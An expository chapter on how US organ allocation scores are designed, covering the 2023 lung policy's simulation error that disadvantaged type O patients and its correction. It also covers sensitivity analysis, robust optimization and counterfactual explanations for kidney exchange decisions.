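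## The US lung allocation policy

An American transplant committee used a tradeoff frontier to design the rule that has ranked patients for donor lungs since March 9, 2023. Patients with type O blood, who can accept lungs from the fewest donors, received fewer transplants in the three months after the rule took effect than in the three months before. The committee had expected the rule to help these patients, and an error in a simulation had hidden the problem.

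### A score that ranks patients

When a donor's lungs become available, a computer removes the patients who can't use them, scores the others, and ranks them from highest to lowest. Hospitals receive offers for their patients in that order and may decline them. Unlike a kidney exchange, the live system doesn't search for the best plan. The designers used optimization only to help choose the scoring formula.

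OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) lists the most points a patient could get for each part of this composite score at its launch:

| Attribute | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Short expected survival without a transplant (over one year) | 25 |
| Long expected survival after a transplant (over five years) | 25 |
| Biological disadvantages: blood type, antibodies and height | 5 each |
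| Patient is under 18 | 20 |
| Patient once donated an organ | 5 |
| Placement efficiency: travel cost, and other effects of distance | 5 each |

The score replaced a system that worked through categories in order. That system generally offered lungs to patients with the donor's blood type before patients with other compatible types. The score dropped that preference, partly so that a very sick patient with a different but compatible type could come first.

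### Working backwards from outcomes

Committees had usually proposed weights before simulating the results. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, describe how a team from MIT and UNOS reversed the order. The committee discussed which outcomes it wanted, and a program searched for weights that would produce them. OPTN had also used the analytic hierarchy process to gather opinions on the weights.

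The main obstacle was computing time. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses national transplant data for the government, had a simulator that used records from 2009 to 2011 to estimate what would happen under a proposed rule. Searching for the best weights would have taken a great many slow runs, so the team used a fast approximation instead. The method draws random sets of the six weights, runs the simulator on each, and fits a formula to the results. In the paper's example, the formula for each outcome is a weighted sum:

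```
deaths  ≈  β1·w1 + β2·w2 + ... + β6·w6 + γ
```

Here *w1* to *w6* are the weights in the score, and the fitting chooses the other numbers to match the simulator as closely as possible. Once every outcome has a formula like this, a computer can find the best weights almost instantly by solving a problem such as:

```
minimize     deaths
subject to   gap between age groups      ≤ 0.36
             gap between sexes           ≤ 0.38
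             gap between height groups   ≤ 0.32
             gap between blood types     ≤ 0.12
             median distance             ≤ 167 nautical miles
             children's transplant rate  ≥ (1 + α) × 3.96
```

A gap is the largest difference between any two groups in transplants per patient-year of waiting. The limits are the old policy's results, so with α at zero the new policy must do at least as well on every constrained measure. Raising α requires more transplants for children, and solving the problem again gives the new minimum number of deaths. This is the epsilon-constraint method applied to predicted outcomes. The approximation is crude because, in a weighted sum, an extra point of weight always has the same effect, whatever the other weights are.

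The team put the method into an interactive dashboard. In an illustrative run, the user asked for the fewest deaths, with a median distance of at most 200 nautical miles and no drop in the transplant rate for children under 12. Within seconds, the dashboard returned weights that reduced simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932. The resulting policy gave weight to the two survival measures, distance and childhood, but not to biological disadvantages, presumably because none of the user's targets required it. If no policy could meet a user's targets, the program returned the weights with the smallest total shortfall.

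### Choosing 10% and 5%

The team used the same method to plot deaths on the waiting list against travel distance. For each limit on the median distance, the program looked for the weights that minimized deaths without widening the gaps between groups. At the old policy's distance, the best weights prevented more than 100 simulated deaths a year, and allowing longer journeys prevented more. The committee gave placement efficiency 10% of the score, which was about where the curve bent. A lower weight made lungs travel farther without preventing many more deaths, while a higher one shortened distances but significantly increased deaths.

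For blood type, the team generated 10,000 policies with random weights and predicted the transplant rates under each one. In these predictions, type O patients received more transplants and all other patients received fewer as the weight on biological disadvantages rose. A very large weight produced large differences between blood types. The committee used this analysis to help justify a blood-type weight of only 5%.

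In 2021, SRTR ran full simulations of several candidate policies, using a newer version of its simulator. All of the simulations predicted higher transplant rates for type O patients. The committee concluded that extra points for type O might be unfair to everyone else and left the weight at 5%, but it added the number of transplants by blood type to the results OPTN would monitor after launch.

### Why type O patients lost transplants

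Type O patients made up about half the waiting list before and after the launch. They received 308 transplants in the three months before it and 276 in the three months after, while transplants rose for every other blood type. Their share of all transplants fell from 45.8% to 35.4%. Type O patients also waited longer than others and were sicker by the time they had surgery, although they had been no sicker when they joined the list. The share of lungs from type O donors that went to type O patients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%.

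SRTR staff investigated the difference and found that their simulation had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, even though type O patients can generally accept only type O lungs. The predicted increase for type O patients had therefore included transplants that could never take place. The error did not lead to mismatched transplants, because the live system screens out incompatible patients.

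The faulty prediction had hidden a weakness in the score. A weight of 5% suggests that type O patients got 5 points, but the points also depended on a rating scale. For a patient who is incompatible with a fraction *x* of donors, the scale worked out as:

```
points  =  5 × (100^x − 1) / 99
```

OPTN used this steep curve for blood type, antibodies and height alike, to give the most help to patients with almost no compatible donors. Only someone with no compatible donors at all would get 5 points. Antibodies can bring a patient close to that, but blood type alone cannot, because even type O patients are compatible with half of all donors. They therefore got 0.455 points out of a possible 100 for the whole score. The correction gave them the full 5:

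| Blood type | Incompatible donors | Original points | Points from September 27, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 0.455 | 5.000 |
| B | 38% | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 14% | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose lungs from a type O donor could go to either of two otherwise identical patients, one type O and one type A. Under the original scale, the type O patient led by 0.41 points, so a type A patient who was slightly sicker or closer would have come first. The correction raised that lead to 4.7 points. The published policy included the 0.455 figure, but readers could not tell from it how many transplants type O patients would lose.

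A simple table of simulated transplants by donor and recipient blood type would have shown which were impossible. OPTN's plan for monitoring the correction includes such a table for real transplants.

### The correction and its effects

The committee could have raised the weight on blood type, but analysts found that changing the rating scale generally helped type O patients more without increasing overall deaths. Committee leaders reviewed 11 scales and passed six to the full committee. It rejected two that tied the points to recent medical urgency scores, because those scales would have needed frequent updates.

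The committee compared the other four using a corrected simulator and a match-run analysis. In a match-run analysis, analysts reorder the ranked lists from real donations by a proposed score and assume that the lungs would go to the patient now in the position where a hospital originally accepted them. Real lists already leave out incompatible patients, so a match-run analysis before the launch might have exposed the problem. But the method cannot predict how hospitals will behave differently under a new rule.

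Under the new policy, the median distance that lungs travelled had already risen from about 200 nautical miles to 359. One proposed scale would have raised it to 467. The committee chose another scale that gave type O patients the same 5 points, with an estimated median of 409. The change took effect on September 27, 2023, more than six months after the policy launched.

Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), at SRTR and elsewhere, later measured the correction's effect in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*. They compared about 2,800 adults who were waiting in the six and a half months before the correction with a similar number in an equal period afterwards. The type O transplant rate rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 13% to 47%) after adjustment for differences such as urgency, height and hospital, but it was still the lowest of any blood type.

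They also estimated what would have happened if the corrected scale had applied from the start. About 58 more transplants would have gone to type O patients, about 48 fewer to type A and 10 fewer to type B. Total deaths on the waiting list would have stayed at about 105, with 4.6 fewer among type O patients and 4.8 more among types A and B. The original scale seems to have changed who died on the waiting list more than how many did. However, the method held the total number of transplants fixed and didn't count later harm to patients who survived a longer wait but were sicker at surgery.

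The correction also reduced the advantage that taller patients had over shorter ones, even though OPTN hadn't changed the points for height. Changing one part of a composite score changes the influence of all the others, and Lyden and colleagues warn that the effects may be counterintuitive.

The main prediction, fewer deaths on the waiting list, held up better. Simulations in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* had projected a fall of about 20% in waiting-list mortality. In *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reports that waiting-list mortality fell after the launch and survival six months after surgery stayed the same. Even among type O patients, the unadjusted death rate on the list fell by about 32% in the period before the correction, according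 to monitoring data that Lyden and colleagues cite. These before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the policy's effect from other changes over the same months.

### How OPTN disclosed the error

OPTN explained the simulation error in its August 2023 proposal for the correction, but not until the tenth page. The summary at the front mentioned only that the model had predicted more type O transplants and that their share had fallen.

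The American Society of Transplant Surgeons made a similar complaint about OPTN's six-month monitoring report, according to the Chicago Tribune's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* (2024). In a letter to OPTN, the surgeons called the disclosure of the error "hidden in plain sight" and said the report should have opened with it. They also asked how many patients the error had affected. OPTN replied that its monitoring had "worked as intended" and that it had informed people appropriately. It refused to publish its analysis of the cause, saying that confidentiality encourages participants to be candid.

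Estimates of how many transplants type O patients lost depend on the baseline. According to the Tribune, OPTN reported about 35 fewer type O transplants than expected in the first three months, while a University of Colorado team estimated that type O patients had lost 138 because of the error. The drop from 308 type O transplants to 276 understates the loss, because total transplants rose from about 670 to 780. If type O patients had kept their earlier share, they would have received about 357 transplants, 81 more than they did. Lyden and colleagues' estimate of 58 is lower, even though it covers a longer period, because it compares the original scale with the corrected one rather than with the old system.

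OPTN's argument for confidentiality is reasonable for staff interviews but weaker for the simulator. OPTN could publish which tests the simulator had passed before the launch, and which it would have to pass in future, without identifying anyone.

### More weight on distance

In October 2025, HRSA's preliminary analysis found that more lungs had been going to patients out of sequence since the new score began. This happens when the organization that handles a donation skips patients on the ranked list, for example because an organ might spoil during a long series of refusals. OPTN's board responded in November with an emergency change, which took effect on May 7, 2026. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* explains that the change raised placement efficiency from the committee's 10% to 15% and reduced everything else in proportion. The maximum for blood type fell from 5 points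 to 4.72, going from half the maximum for distance to less than a third.

On the team's original frontier, giving placement efficiency more than 10% of the weight increased deaths. But that frontier had no axis for lungs allocated out of sequence, and it relied on old data. It also assumed that the program would choose the best set of weights for each distance. The board instead reduced the other weights proportionally, so the new policy may not be on the frontier.

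The lung committee unanimously opposed the change. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups told HRSA and OPTN in a letter that modelling pointed to more deaths on the waiting list, especially among hard-to-match patients. They also argued that the problem of out-of-sequence lungs had largely resolved itself. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that give this some support. Across all organs, the out-of-sequence share fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026, after federal scrutiny but before the new weights took effect.

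According to the trade magazine RT, researchers from Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University later modelled the change with data on 3,917 patients. Of the patients who ranked in the top ten for a donor's lungs under the earlier score, 23.9% dropped out of the top ten. Patients with hard-to-match characteristics such as type O blood lost the most priority.

HRSA expects shorter journeys, simpler logistics and better compliance with the ranking, though it acknowledges that the change won't eliminate out-of-sequence allocation. In a public comment, Neeraj Sinha, who works for an OPTN member institution, reversed his earlier opposition. He argued that giving distance more weight could reduce the incentive to keep patients listed until they are extremely ill, and might save more years of life in the long run even if deaths rose at first. He still wanted new modelling for type O patients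 before any further change.

This argument might prove right, but the evidence for the change looks thin. The 2023 error is a reason to check simulations more carefully rather than rely on monitoring alone, because monitoring found the type O problem only after patients had lost transplants. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that the new weights apply to everyone on the waiting list. OPTN normally invites public comment before a major change. Comment on this one closed on July 3, 2026, and HRSA describes the new weights as in force while the proposal goes through the formal policy process.

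### Designing a score for kidneys

OPTN is developing a similar score for kidneys from deceased donors. The existing system sorts patients into classes with hard boundaries. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a new algorithm that simulates a year of kidney allocation in about 15 seconds, while the old program took more than six hours. The algorithm was used to simulate 50,000 policies. If each simulation covered one year, that would have taken 34 years on a single computer with the old program and less than nine days with the new one. The paper highlights four policies that balance the goals differently, and committee members could explore the results on an interactive website.

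With a simulator this fast, designers can test thousands of policies directly and rely less on approximations like the one for lungs. But the new algorithm uses the same model as the old simulator, so any mistake in the model would affect all 50,000 results.

The kidney score is still unfinished. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024* (2024) explains that in September 2023 the board told the committee to add goals for reducing the number of unused kidneys and out-of-sequence allocations. According to HRSA's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), the committee was still discussing these goals and further modelling, and HRSA still listed that update among its policy projects in June 2026. Both goals depend on human decisions. Anagnostides and colleagues report that the out-of-sequence share of kidneys rose from 2% in 2020 to 18% in 2023, after the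 government began monitoring organ procurement organizations more closely for wasted organs. A simulator that assumes fixed behaviour would miss such a change.

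## Sensitivity analysis

The lung score gave type O patients too few transplants largely because of the shape of one rating scale. Sensitivity analysis is a way to find such dependence before a policy takes effect. Analysts change an input or a weight, find the best plan again, and see how different it is. (Counterfactual explanations work the other way round, from a wanted outcome to the smallest change that would produce it.)

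### Shadow prices

The analysis is easiest for linear programs, which are like integer programs except that the variables can be fractions. Each constraint in a linear program has a shadow price, the rate at which the best score changes as the constraint becomes slightly tighter or looser.

Suppose the twelve-pair scheme could carry out fractions of exchanges and had to provide at least *f* transplants to hard-to-match patients. The best possible total would be 10 − 2*f*, so the requirement's shadow price would be two transplants per hard-to-match patient. This holds for *f* from 0 to 2, beyond which there are no more hard-to-match patients to serve. Analysts can also calculate how much one number in the objective can change before the current plan stops being optimal. *Sensitivity analysis for linear changes of the constraint matrix* (2024) notes that this is more complicated when several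 numbers change together.

Real exchanges are all or nothing, which changes the costs:

| Hard-to-match patients required | Best total with fractions | Best total with whole exchanges | True cost of the added patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

The shadow price is correct for both patients together but wrong for each one separately. A committee that relied on it might agree to help one patient, expecting to lose two transplants, then refuse to help the other because it expected to lose two more. It would actually have given up three transplants to help one patient, when giving up a fourth would have helped both. Some solvers don't report shadow prices for integer problems. The *Cardinal Optimizer (COPT) User Guide* (2022), for example, lists them as available only for linear programs.

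The prices that proved the ten-transplant plan optimal are also unreliable forecasts of how the total would change if a pair joined or withdrew. Pair 1 has a price of 4, and the total would fall by four if it withdrew. But if an identical pair joined, the total would rise by only one, because pairs 2, 3 and 4 can take part in just one exchange. The new pair would be best used with pair 5 and H1. Pair 5 has a price of 1, but its withdrawal would reduce the total by two, because pair 6 would lose its partner. Prices of 2 for pair 5 and 0 for pair 6 would also have proved the plan optimal, so prices can be valid as a proof and still forecast poorly.

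### Breakpoints and jumps

Changing a weight can also have uneven effects. In the twelve-pair pool, the optimal plan drops from ten transplants to six as the bonus for each hard-to-match patient rises past 2. A value at which the optimal plan changes is called a breakpoint.

Someone watching only the best score would not notice this change. The score is 10 at a bonus of 1.99 and 10.02 at 2.01, but eight of the twelve patients have different outcomes. Jumps like this can happen in linear programs too. *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* (Istace, Derval and colleagues, 2026) shows that when costs change, the best score moves smoothly while the decisions behind it may not. It also proves that the set of all plans within a small tolerance of the best score does change continuously. In the twelve-pair pool, a committee that asked for every plan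 within half a point of the best would see both plans at any bonus from 1.75 to 2.25.

The simplest way to look for breakpoints is to solve the problem again at each point on a grid of weights. This works with any solver, but it locates each breakpoint only to within one grid step and can miss a plan that is optimal only between two grid points.

Parametric integer programming covers every value in a range. Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems*, describe a widely used approach called the Eisner-Severance method:

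1. Solve the problem at both ends of the range.
2. Calculate the weight at which the two resulting plans have equal scores.
3. Solve again at that weight. If no plan scores higher, it is a breakpoint. Otherwise, repeat the process on each side.

For bonuses from 0 to 10, the first two runs give the plans with ten and six transplants. Their scores, 10 and 6 + 2*B*, are equal when *B* is 2, and a third run finds no better plan. Three runs are therefore enough to find the best plan for every bonus in the range. In general, the method takes between 2*n* − 1 and 3*n* − 2 runs, where *n* is the number of plans needed to cover the range.

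That number can be enormous. In some shortest-route problems, it grows faster than any fixed power of the network's size, even on a flat map where roads cross only at junctions. Analysts can then use a smaller set that, for every weight, includes a plan scoring close to the best. But a plan that scores within 1% of the best may serve quite different people from those the best plan serves.

Solving a large problem even once can be slow, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse the work. In *Mixed-Integer Program Sensitivity Analysis via Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Deza, Badilla and Dey (2026) solve a problem once and store the solver's search tree and the dual values from each branch. When an input changes, they use the stored values to calculate a limit on the new best score. One of their tests used auctions in which each item can go to only one winning bid. This problem has the same mathematical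 form as a kidney exchange in which each pair can join only one cycle.

For changes to a single input, the limits were typically within a fraction of a percent of the true optimum and took less than a millisecond to calculate. Gurobi took 2,000 to 240,000 times as long to find limits at least as good. The method first needs a complete search tree from a basic solver, which can be a serious obstacle. Within 12 hours, that solver finished 921 of 1,000 auction problems but only 113 of 1,000 problems of another type. The method also gives a limit on the score without producing the new plan, so a committee would have to solve the problem again to see who gains and who loses.

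When Deza and colleagues changed a single number in the objective, they tested only changes that worked against the existing plan, because any other change would leave it optimal. Overseers can do the same. For example, they don't need to test a higher score for {1,2,3,4} if the plan already includes it.

### Who gains and who loses

Zhang and colleagues calculate that in very large pools, fairness rules typically reduce the total by less than 1%. But who receives a transplant can change completely even when the total barely changes.

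Klaassen, de Klerk and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Allocation Strategies Can Boost Kidney Exchange Programs*, found a clear example when they simulated six years of the Dutch kidney exchange under its existing rules and a new set. The new rules put certain patients with many antibodies first and allow some transplants across blood types. The last kidney in each chain goes to someone on the ordinary waiting list. The median number of these kidneys was 25 under both sets of rules, but the recipients changed:

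| Waiting-list patients | Existing rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Selected patients with many antibodies | 10 | 25 |
| Other patients with many antibodies | 5 | 0 |
| Long-waiting patients | 8 | 0 |
| Other patients | 1 | 0 |

An analysis that reported only the total would have found no effect. (The figures are medians from 30 simulations, so they don't always add up to the total.)

A new weight can also affect outcomes that the score doesn't measure. In December 2014, the United States gave highly sensitized patients, who have many antibodies, extra points for kidneys from deceased donors. According to the *Canadian Highly Sensitized Patient Program Report*, their transplant rate rose from 2.4% to 13.4% in the first year. But kidneys travelled farther, and the share of shipped kidneys that spent more than 24 hours in cold storage rose from 21.4% to 29.2%. This raised the risk that a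 kidney would be slow to start working but didn't affect transplant survival at six months. A sensitivity analysis therefore needs to report side effects as well as who gains and loses.

### Sampling weights and facts together

When several inputs are uncertain, testing one at a time can miss their combined effect. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis repeatedly draws weights and uncertain data at random and ranks the options for each draw. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) explains that this gives the probability that each option takes each rank. The method varies the weights because a committee's stated preferences usually fit many sets of them. *Multiple criteria decision analysis with the SRF-II method* (2020), which applies the method to choosing a new use for a historic building, calls relying on just one set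 "meaningless and arbitrary to some extent". The lung team's 10,000 random policies served a similar purpose.

If every transplant in the twelve-pair pool is certain to go ahead and analysts draw the bonus uniformly from 0 to 4, the plan with six transplants scores highest in 50% of draws. If they also draw the chance of a transplant going ahead from 50% to 100%, using the same chance for every transplant in a draw, that share rises to about 65%.

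The 65% depends heavily on the chosen range of bonuses, so it is not the probability that the plan with six is right. If every transplant is certain to go ahead, the plan with six never scores higher than the plan with ten when bonuses range from 0 to 2, but it scores higher in 80% of draws when they range from 0 to 10. Choosing the range is itself a judgement about how much hard-to-match patients should count.

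It is clearer to keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart. If *p* is the chance that each transplant can go ahead, and one failure stops the whole exchange, the plan with six has the higher expected score when the bonus exceeds 4*p* + 1/*p* − 3:

| Chance for each transplant | Bonus at which the best plan changes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.7 |
| 70% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.0 |

The scheme can use its records to choose the row, and the committee can debate the bonus. A committee that favours a bonus of 1.5 would choose ten transplants if all were certain, and six if each had a 70% chance.

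### Uncertain facts and disputed values

Similarly, *Quantifying uncertainty*, a guide to estimating the burden of disease, follows Bilcke and colleagues (2011) in distinguishing uncertainty about the true value of a number, uncertainty about the structure of a model, and "normative or subjective modelling choices". A laboratory can test whether H1 would react against a donor's kidney, but the bonus for H1 is a choice of the third kind, so no test can find its correct value.

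Analysts can also estimate how much learning a fact would improve a decision, as *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) recommends. Suppose the committee has chosen a bonus of 1.5 and thinks the chance for each transplant is equally likely to be 70% or 100%. Learning which is true could change the plan but would improve the expected result by only about 0.09 of an ordinary transplant. The two plans score almost the same at 70%, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm.

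Robust optimization is designed for decisions that must be made before all the facts are known. Analysts specify a set of possible circumstances and choose the plan with the best worst-case result. *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (McElfresh, Bidkhori and Dickerson, 2018) compares a chain of five transplants with a pair of two-way swaps. If one transplant fails, the chain may produce nothing, but one swap will still go ahead. The paper's method needs only a limit on the number of failures, which is easier to estimate than a separate probability for every transplant. In tests that included American exchange data from 2010 to 2016, with one to five failures, the robust plans typically did about 1% better on average and gave slightly more consistent results.

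Someone still has to decide how cautious to be. In the twelve-pair pool, one failure would in the worst case leave six transplants under the plan with ten, and three under the plan with six, including one for a hard-to-match patient. When planning for that worst case, the best plan changes at a bonus of 3 instead of 2, whereas maximizing the expected score lowered this threshold.

Maximizing the expected score can also disadvantage hard-to-match patients if their transplants fail more often. Bidkhori, Dickerson and colleagues (2020), in *Kidney Exchange with Inhomogeneous Edge Existence Uncertainty*, cite an estimate that about 85% of transplants planned by the American exchange failed, and warn that allowing for risk would probably lower these patients' priority. If H1's and H2's transplants each had a 50% chance and all others had 90%, the plan with six would need a bonus of about 5.5.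 Correcting for failure, which looks like a technical change, would then undo most of the priority that the committee had given these patients on moral grounds.

McElfresh and colleagues also apply robust optimization to uncertain weights, including those that policymakers disagree about, though they acknowledge that nobody can measure a transplant's "true" social utility. This is harder to justify than preparing for the worst case in transplant failures, where some set of transplants will fail and everyone can count the ones that remain. When people disagree about values, there may be no true weight to discover, and their scores have no common unit.

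Suppose one committee member, Ana, wants no bonus for hard-to-match patients, and another, Ben, wants a bonus of 4. Ben could express exactly the same priorities by giving hard-to-match patients 1 point and everyone else 0.2:

| Plan | Ana's score | Ben's score | Ben's score, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten transplants | 10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Seven transplants | 7 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Six transplants | 6 | 14 | 2.8 |

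With Ben's original scores, the plan with ten has the best worst case, which gives Ana her first choice. After the rescaling, the plan with six has the best worst case, so Ben gets his first choice even though neither of them has changed their mind. Analysts could require everyone to use the same scale, but the choice of scale would then help to decide the dispute. A committee would do better to look at the plans that different bonuses produce and then debate or vote on them.

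### When a stable result is still wrong

People may not need to agree on the weights if many different weights produce the same plan. Every member who wants a bonus above 2 can support the plan with six transplants, whether they would choose 3 or 300. For the survey weights on age, drinking and cancer, the order of the profiles mattered more than the exact numbers, so debating small differences in the weights would have achieved little.

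A stable plan can still be wrong, because changing the bonus tests only the bonus. It does not test whether the scheme has recorded the possible exchanges correctly, or whether patients who will soon be too ill for surgery should also have priority, because the formula has no term for them. For this reason, *Model Parameter Estimation and Uncertainty*, a guide to good practice in medical modelling, treats uncertainty about a model's structure as separate from uncertainty about its numbers. The lung simulations of 2021 all predicted more transplants for type O patients, but they all misrepresented which lungs those patients could accept.

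The Dutch study shows how large a shared error can be. Under the existing rules, 44% of incompatible pairs received transplants in the simulation, compared with 29% in the real exchange. For the selected patients with many antibodies, the rates were 26% and 9%. One possible reason is that the model took its rates of withdrawal and failed matches from data for 2003 to 2011. The new rules raised the simulated rate for all incompatible pairs to 53%, but this gain of 9 percentage points is smaller than the 15-point gap between the simulation and reality. The new rules may still be better, since the same error affects the simulated results for both sets of rules, but the size of the improvement is much less certain than it might appear from the consistency of the 30 simulations.

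An unstable result can still be justified. A committee with good reasons for a bonus of 2.1 can defend the plan with six, even though a bonus of 1.9 would have produced the plan with ten. It should expect to explain those reasons to the six patients who lose their transplants.

Analysts can test some shared assumptions by using a different model or comparing predictions with past results. Others become clear only after a policy takes effect. According to *Assessment of access and outcomes of kidney transplantation*, Switzerland used simulations to set the first version of its kidney priority score and corrected the points for antibodies in 2015 after a two-year evaluation.

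## Counterfactual explanations

H1 is not in the plan with ten transplants and will want to know why. The operator could truthfully reply that the program searched every feasible plan and the best one did not include H1, but the same reply applies to H2 and gives neither of them anything to check or dispute.

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced the outcome the person asks about. The usual example is a refused loan. In *Counterfactual explanations for linear optimization* (Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog, 2026), a hypothetical applicant learns that a salary €1,500 higher and a balance €900 higher would have been enough. *Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR* (Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck) applied the idea to optimizers, partly because European data protection law appears to entitle people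 to an explanation of automated decisions, though the extent of that right is disputed.

### What would have to change

The first step is to define the favoured set *D*, the plans that would satisfy the person asking. For H1, these are all the plans that carry out {1,5,H1}. Somebody must also decide which inputs may change and how to measure the size of a change. If *θ₀* stands for the actual inputs, *θ* for the changed ones and *δ* for the distance between them, the problem is:

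```
minimize     δ(θ, θ₀)            over the permitted inputs θ

subject to one of these conditions:
  weak       Opt(θ) ∩ D ≠ ∅      some optimal plan is in D
  strong     Opt(θ) ⊆ D          every optimal plan is in D
  relative   some plan in D is feasible under θ and scores
             at least α × the original best score
```

*Opt(θ)* is the set of optimal plans under the changed inputs, and *α* is a fraction that someone chooses in advance. (Kurtz and colleagues minimize costs, so their relative condition is that the plan costs at most *α* times the original.)

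In the twelve-pair pool, H1's answer depends on which inputs may change:

| Input that may change | Smallest change | Plan that then ties with the plan with ten |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus shared by H1 and H2 | From 0 to 2 | Six transplants, including H1 and H2 |
| H1's own bonus | From 0 to 3 | Seven transplants, including H1 |
| Weights of pairs 2, 3 and 4 | From 1 to 0 each | Seven transplants, including H1 |

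These are weak explanations because each produces only a tie, so the solver might still return the plan with ten. Any shared bonus above 2 is a strong explanation, but there is no smallest number above 2, so there is no smallest strong explanation. Kurtz and colleagues found the same difficulty in linear programs. Engelhardt and colleagues avoid it by allowing only whole-number inputs, which would make the answer for H1 a shared bonus of 3.

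A counterfactual can also change a constraint. Lowering the cap on cycle length from four to three is a strong explanation by itself, because it makes the plan with six the only optimum.

The answer also depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the bonuses for H1 and H2 may change separately. If the distance is the sum of the changes, the smallest change gives H1 a bonus of 3 and H2 nothing. If the distance is the largest single change, the smallest change gives each of them a bonus of 2. H2 gets a transplant only in the second case, though both are correct answers to H1's question.

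### One patient's weight

The 3 in the table is also the number of transplants the scheme would lose by forcing H1 in. Korikov and colleagues prove that the two numbers always match when only the asker's own weight may change. Raising H1's weight adds the same amount to every plan that includes H1 and nothing to the others, so the best plan with H1 catches up when the increase equals the gap:

```
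new weight  =  old weight + (best score − best score with H1 included)
            =  1 + (10 − 7)
            =  4
```

The operator needs only one more run of the optimizer, with H1 forced in. Questions about amounts, such as why an appointment isn't sooner, take a few more runs. In an example from Korikov and colleagues, a patient with a medical urgency of 3 got an appointment three months away. A binary search over urgency levels, with a new run at each step, might find that a level of 5 would have brought the appointment forward to the following month.

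Patients may find it more useful to learn which facts about them would have changed the result than which weights would have. Suppose the scheme used the American exchange's old points for hard-to-match patients and its current points for everything else. The best plan with H1 would then fall 150 points short of the plan with ten. Waiting about six years longer or having once donated an organ would have closed the gap. Being under 18 would not have been enough, because it earns only 100 points.

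H1 is perhaps most likely to ask what would have happened with fewer antibodies, and the method works less well for that question. Fewer antibodies would mean fewer points but more compatible donors, and so more possible exchanges. Korikov and colleagues' formula assumes that the changed input affects only the objective, so it doesn't apply here.

### When the explanation doesn't deliver

A relative explanation doesn't require the favoured plan to be optimal. If *α* is 0.8, a plan with H1 must score at least 8, which a bonus of 1 achieves. But the optimizer would still choose the plan that scores 10, so H1 would miss out. The explanation shows when the scheme could include H1 at a tolerable loss, which is useful to a committee but could easily mislead H1.

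An earlier version of the linear programming paper, *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog, 2024), gives an example. A buyer wants the cheapest food that meets three nutritional requirements, and buys 1,750 grams of wheat from one supplier. A second supplier asks what price changes would lead the buyer to take at least 100 grams of her beans and 250 grams of her rice. The relative explanation is a cut in her wheat price from 500 to 29.1. At that price, the buyer would take only wheat from her, and no beans or rice.

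Under the weak explanation, the second supplier cuts her price for beans from 1,434 to 150 and for rice from 1,336 to 75. Her beans and rice would then cost the same per gram of fat as the first supplier's wheat, and fat is the requirement that determines the purchase. When the researchers ran the solver with these prices, it broke the tie in favour of the first supplier, so the second supplier would have cut her prices by about 90% and still sold nothing. A strong explanation would have protected her, but the solver found none in two hours.

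### Inverse and bilevel optimization

Ordinary optimization finds the best plan for a given set of weights, while inverse optimization finds the smallest change to the weights that would make a given plan optimal. *Counterfactual Explanations for Discrete Optimization* (Korikov, 2022) describes partial inverse optimization, in which the user specifies only some features of the plan. H1's question is of this kind, because H1 wants to be in the plan but has no view on the rest of it.

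A question about a fully specified plan may have no answer even when a looser question does. If H1 asked why the scheme didn't choose {1,5,H1} with {7,8,9,10}, no shared bonus could answer the question, because none makes that plan optimal. But H1's original question has an answer, a bonus of 2, because the plan with six also includes H1.

Finding a weak or strong explanation is also a bilevel optimization problem, meaning that one optimization problem contains another. The outer problem is to choose the inputs, and the inner problem is to find the best plans for them. Weak explanations correspond to the optimistic version, which assumes that ties between best plans are broken in the asker's favor. Strong explanations correspond to the pessimistic version, which assumes that ties are broken against the asker.

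A common way to solve such problems is to alternate between the two levels:

1. Find the smallest change that makes a favoured plan score at least as well as every rival plan found so far.
2. Run the ordinary optimizer with the changed inputs.
3. If it finds a plan that beats the favoured one, add that plan to the list of rivals and repeat. Otherwise, stop.

For H1 and the shared bonus, the first rival is the plan with ten. A bonus of 2 is the smallest that lets a plan with H1 match it. Running the optimizer at that bonus finds no better plan, so the search ends. In a larger pool, each run may produce another rival, and the list of rivals can become very long.

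### How hard explanations are to compute

Engelhardt and colleagues prove that deciding whether a weak or strong explanation exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for integer programs in general, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ. This class contains the problems whose "yes" answers could be checked quickly by someone who could solve any NP problem instantly. Anyone can quickly check a "yes" answer to an NP problem if given the right evidence. For example, a plan with ten transplants shows that ten can be achieved. An explanation is harder to check because, given a proposed change to the inputs, someone must still show that no rival plan beats the favoured one, which is itself an NP-hard problem.

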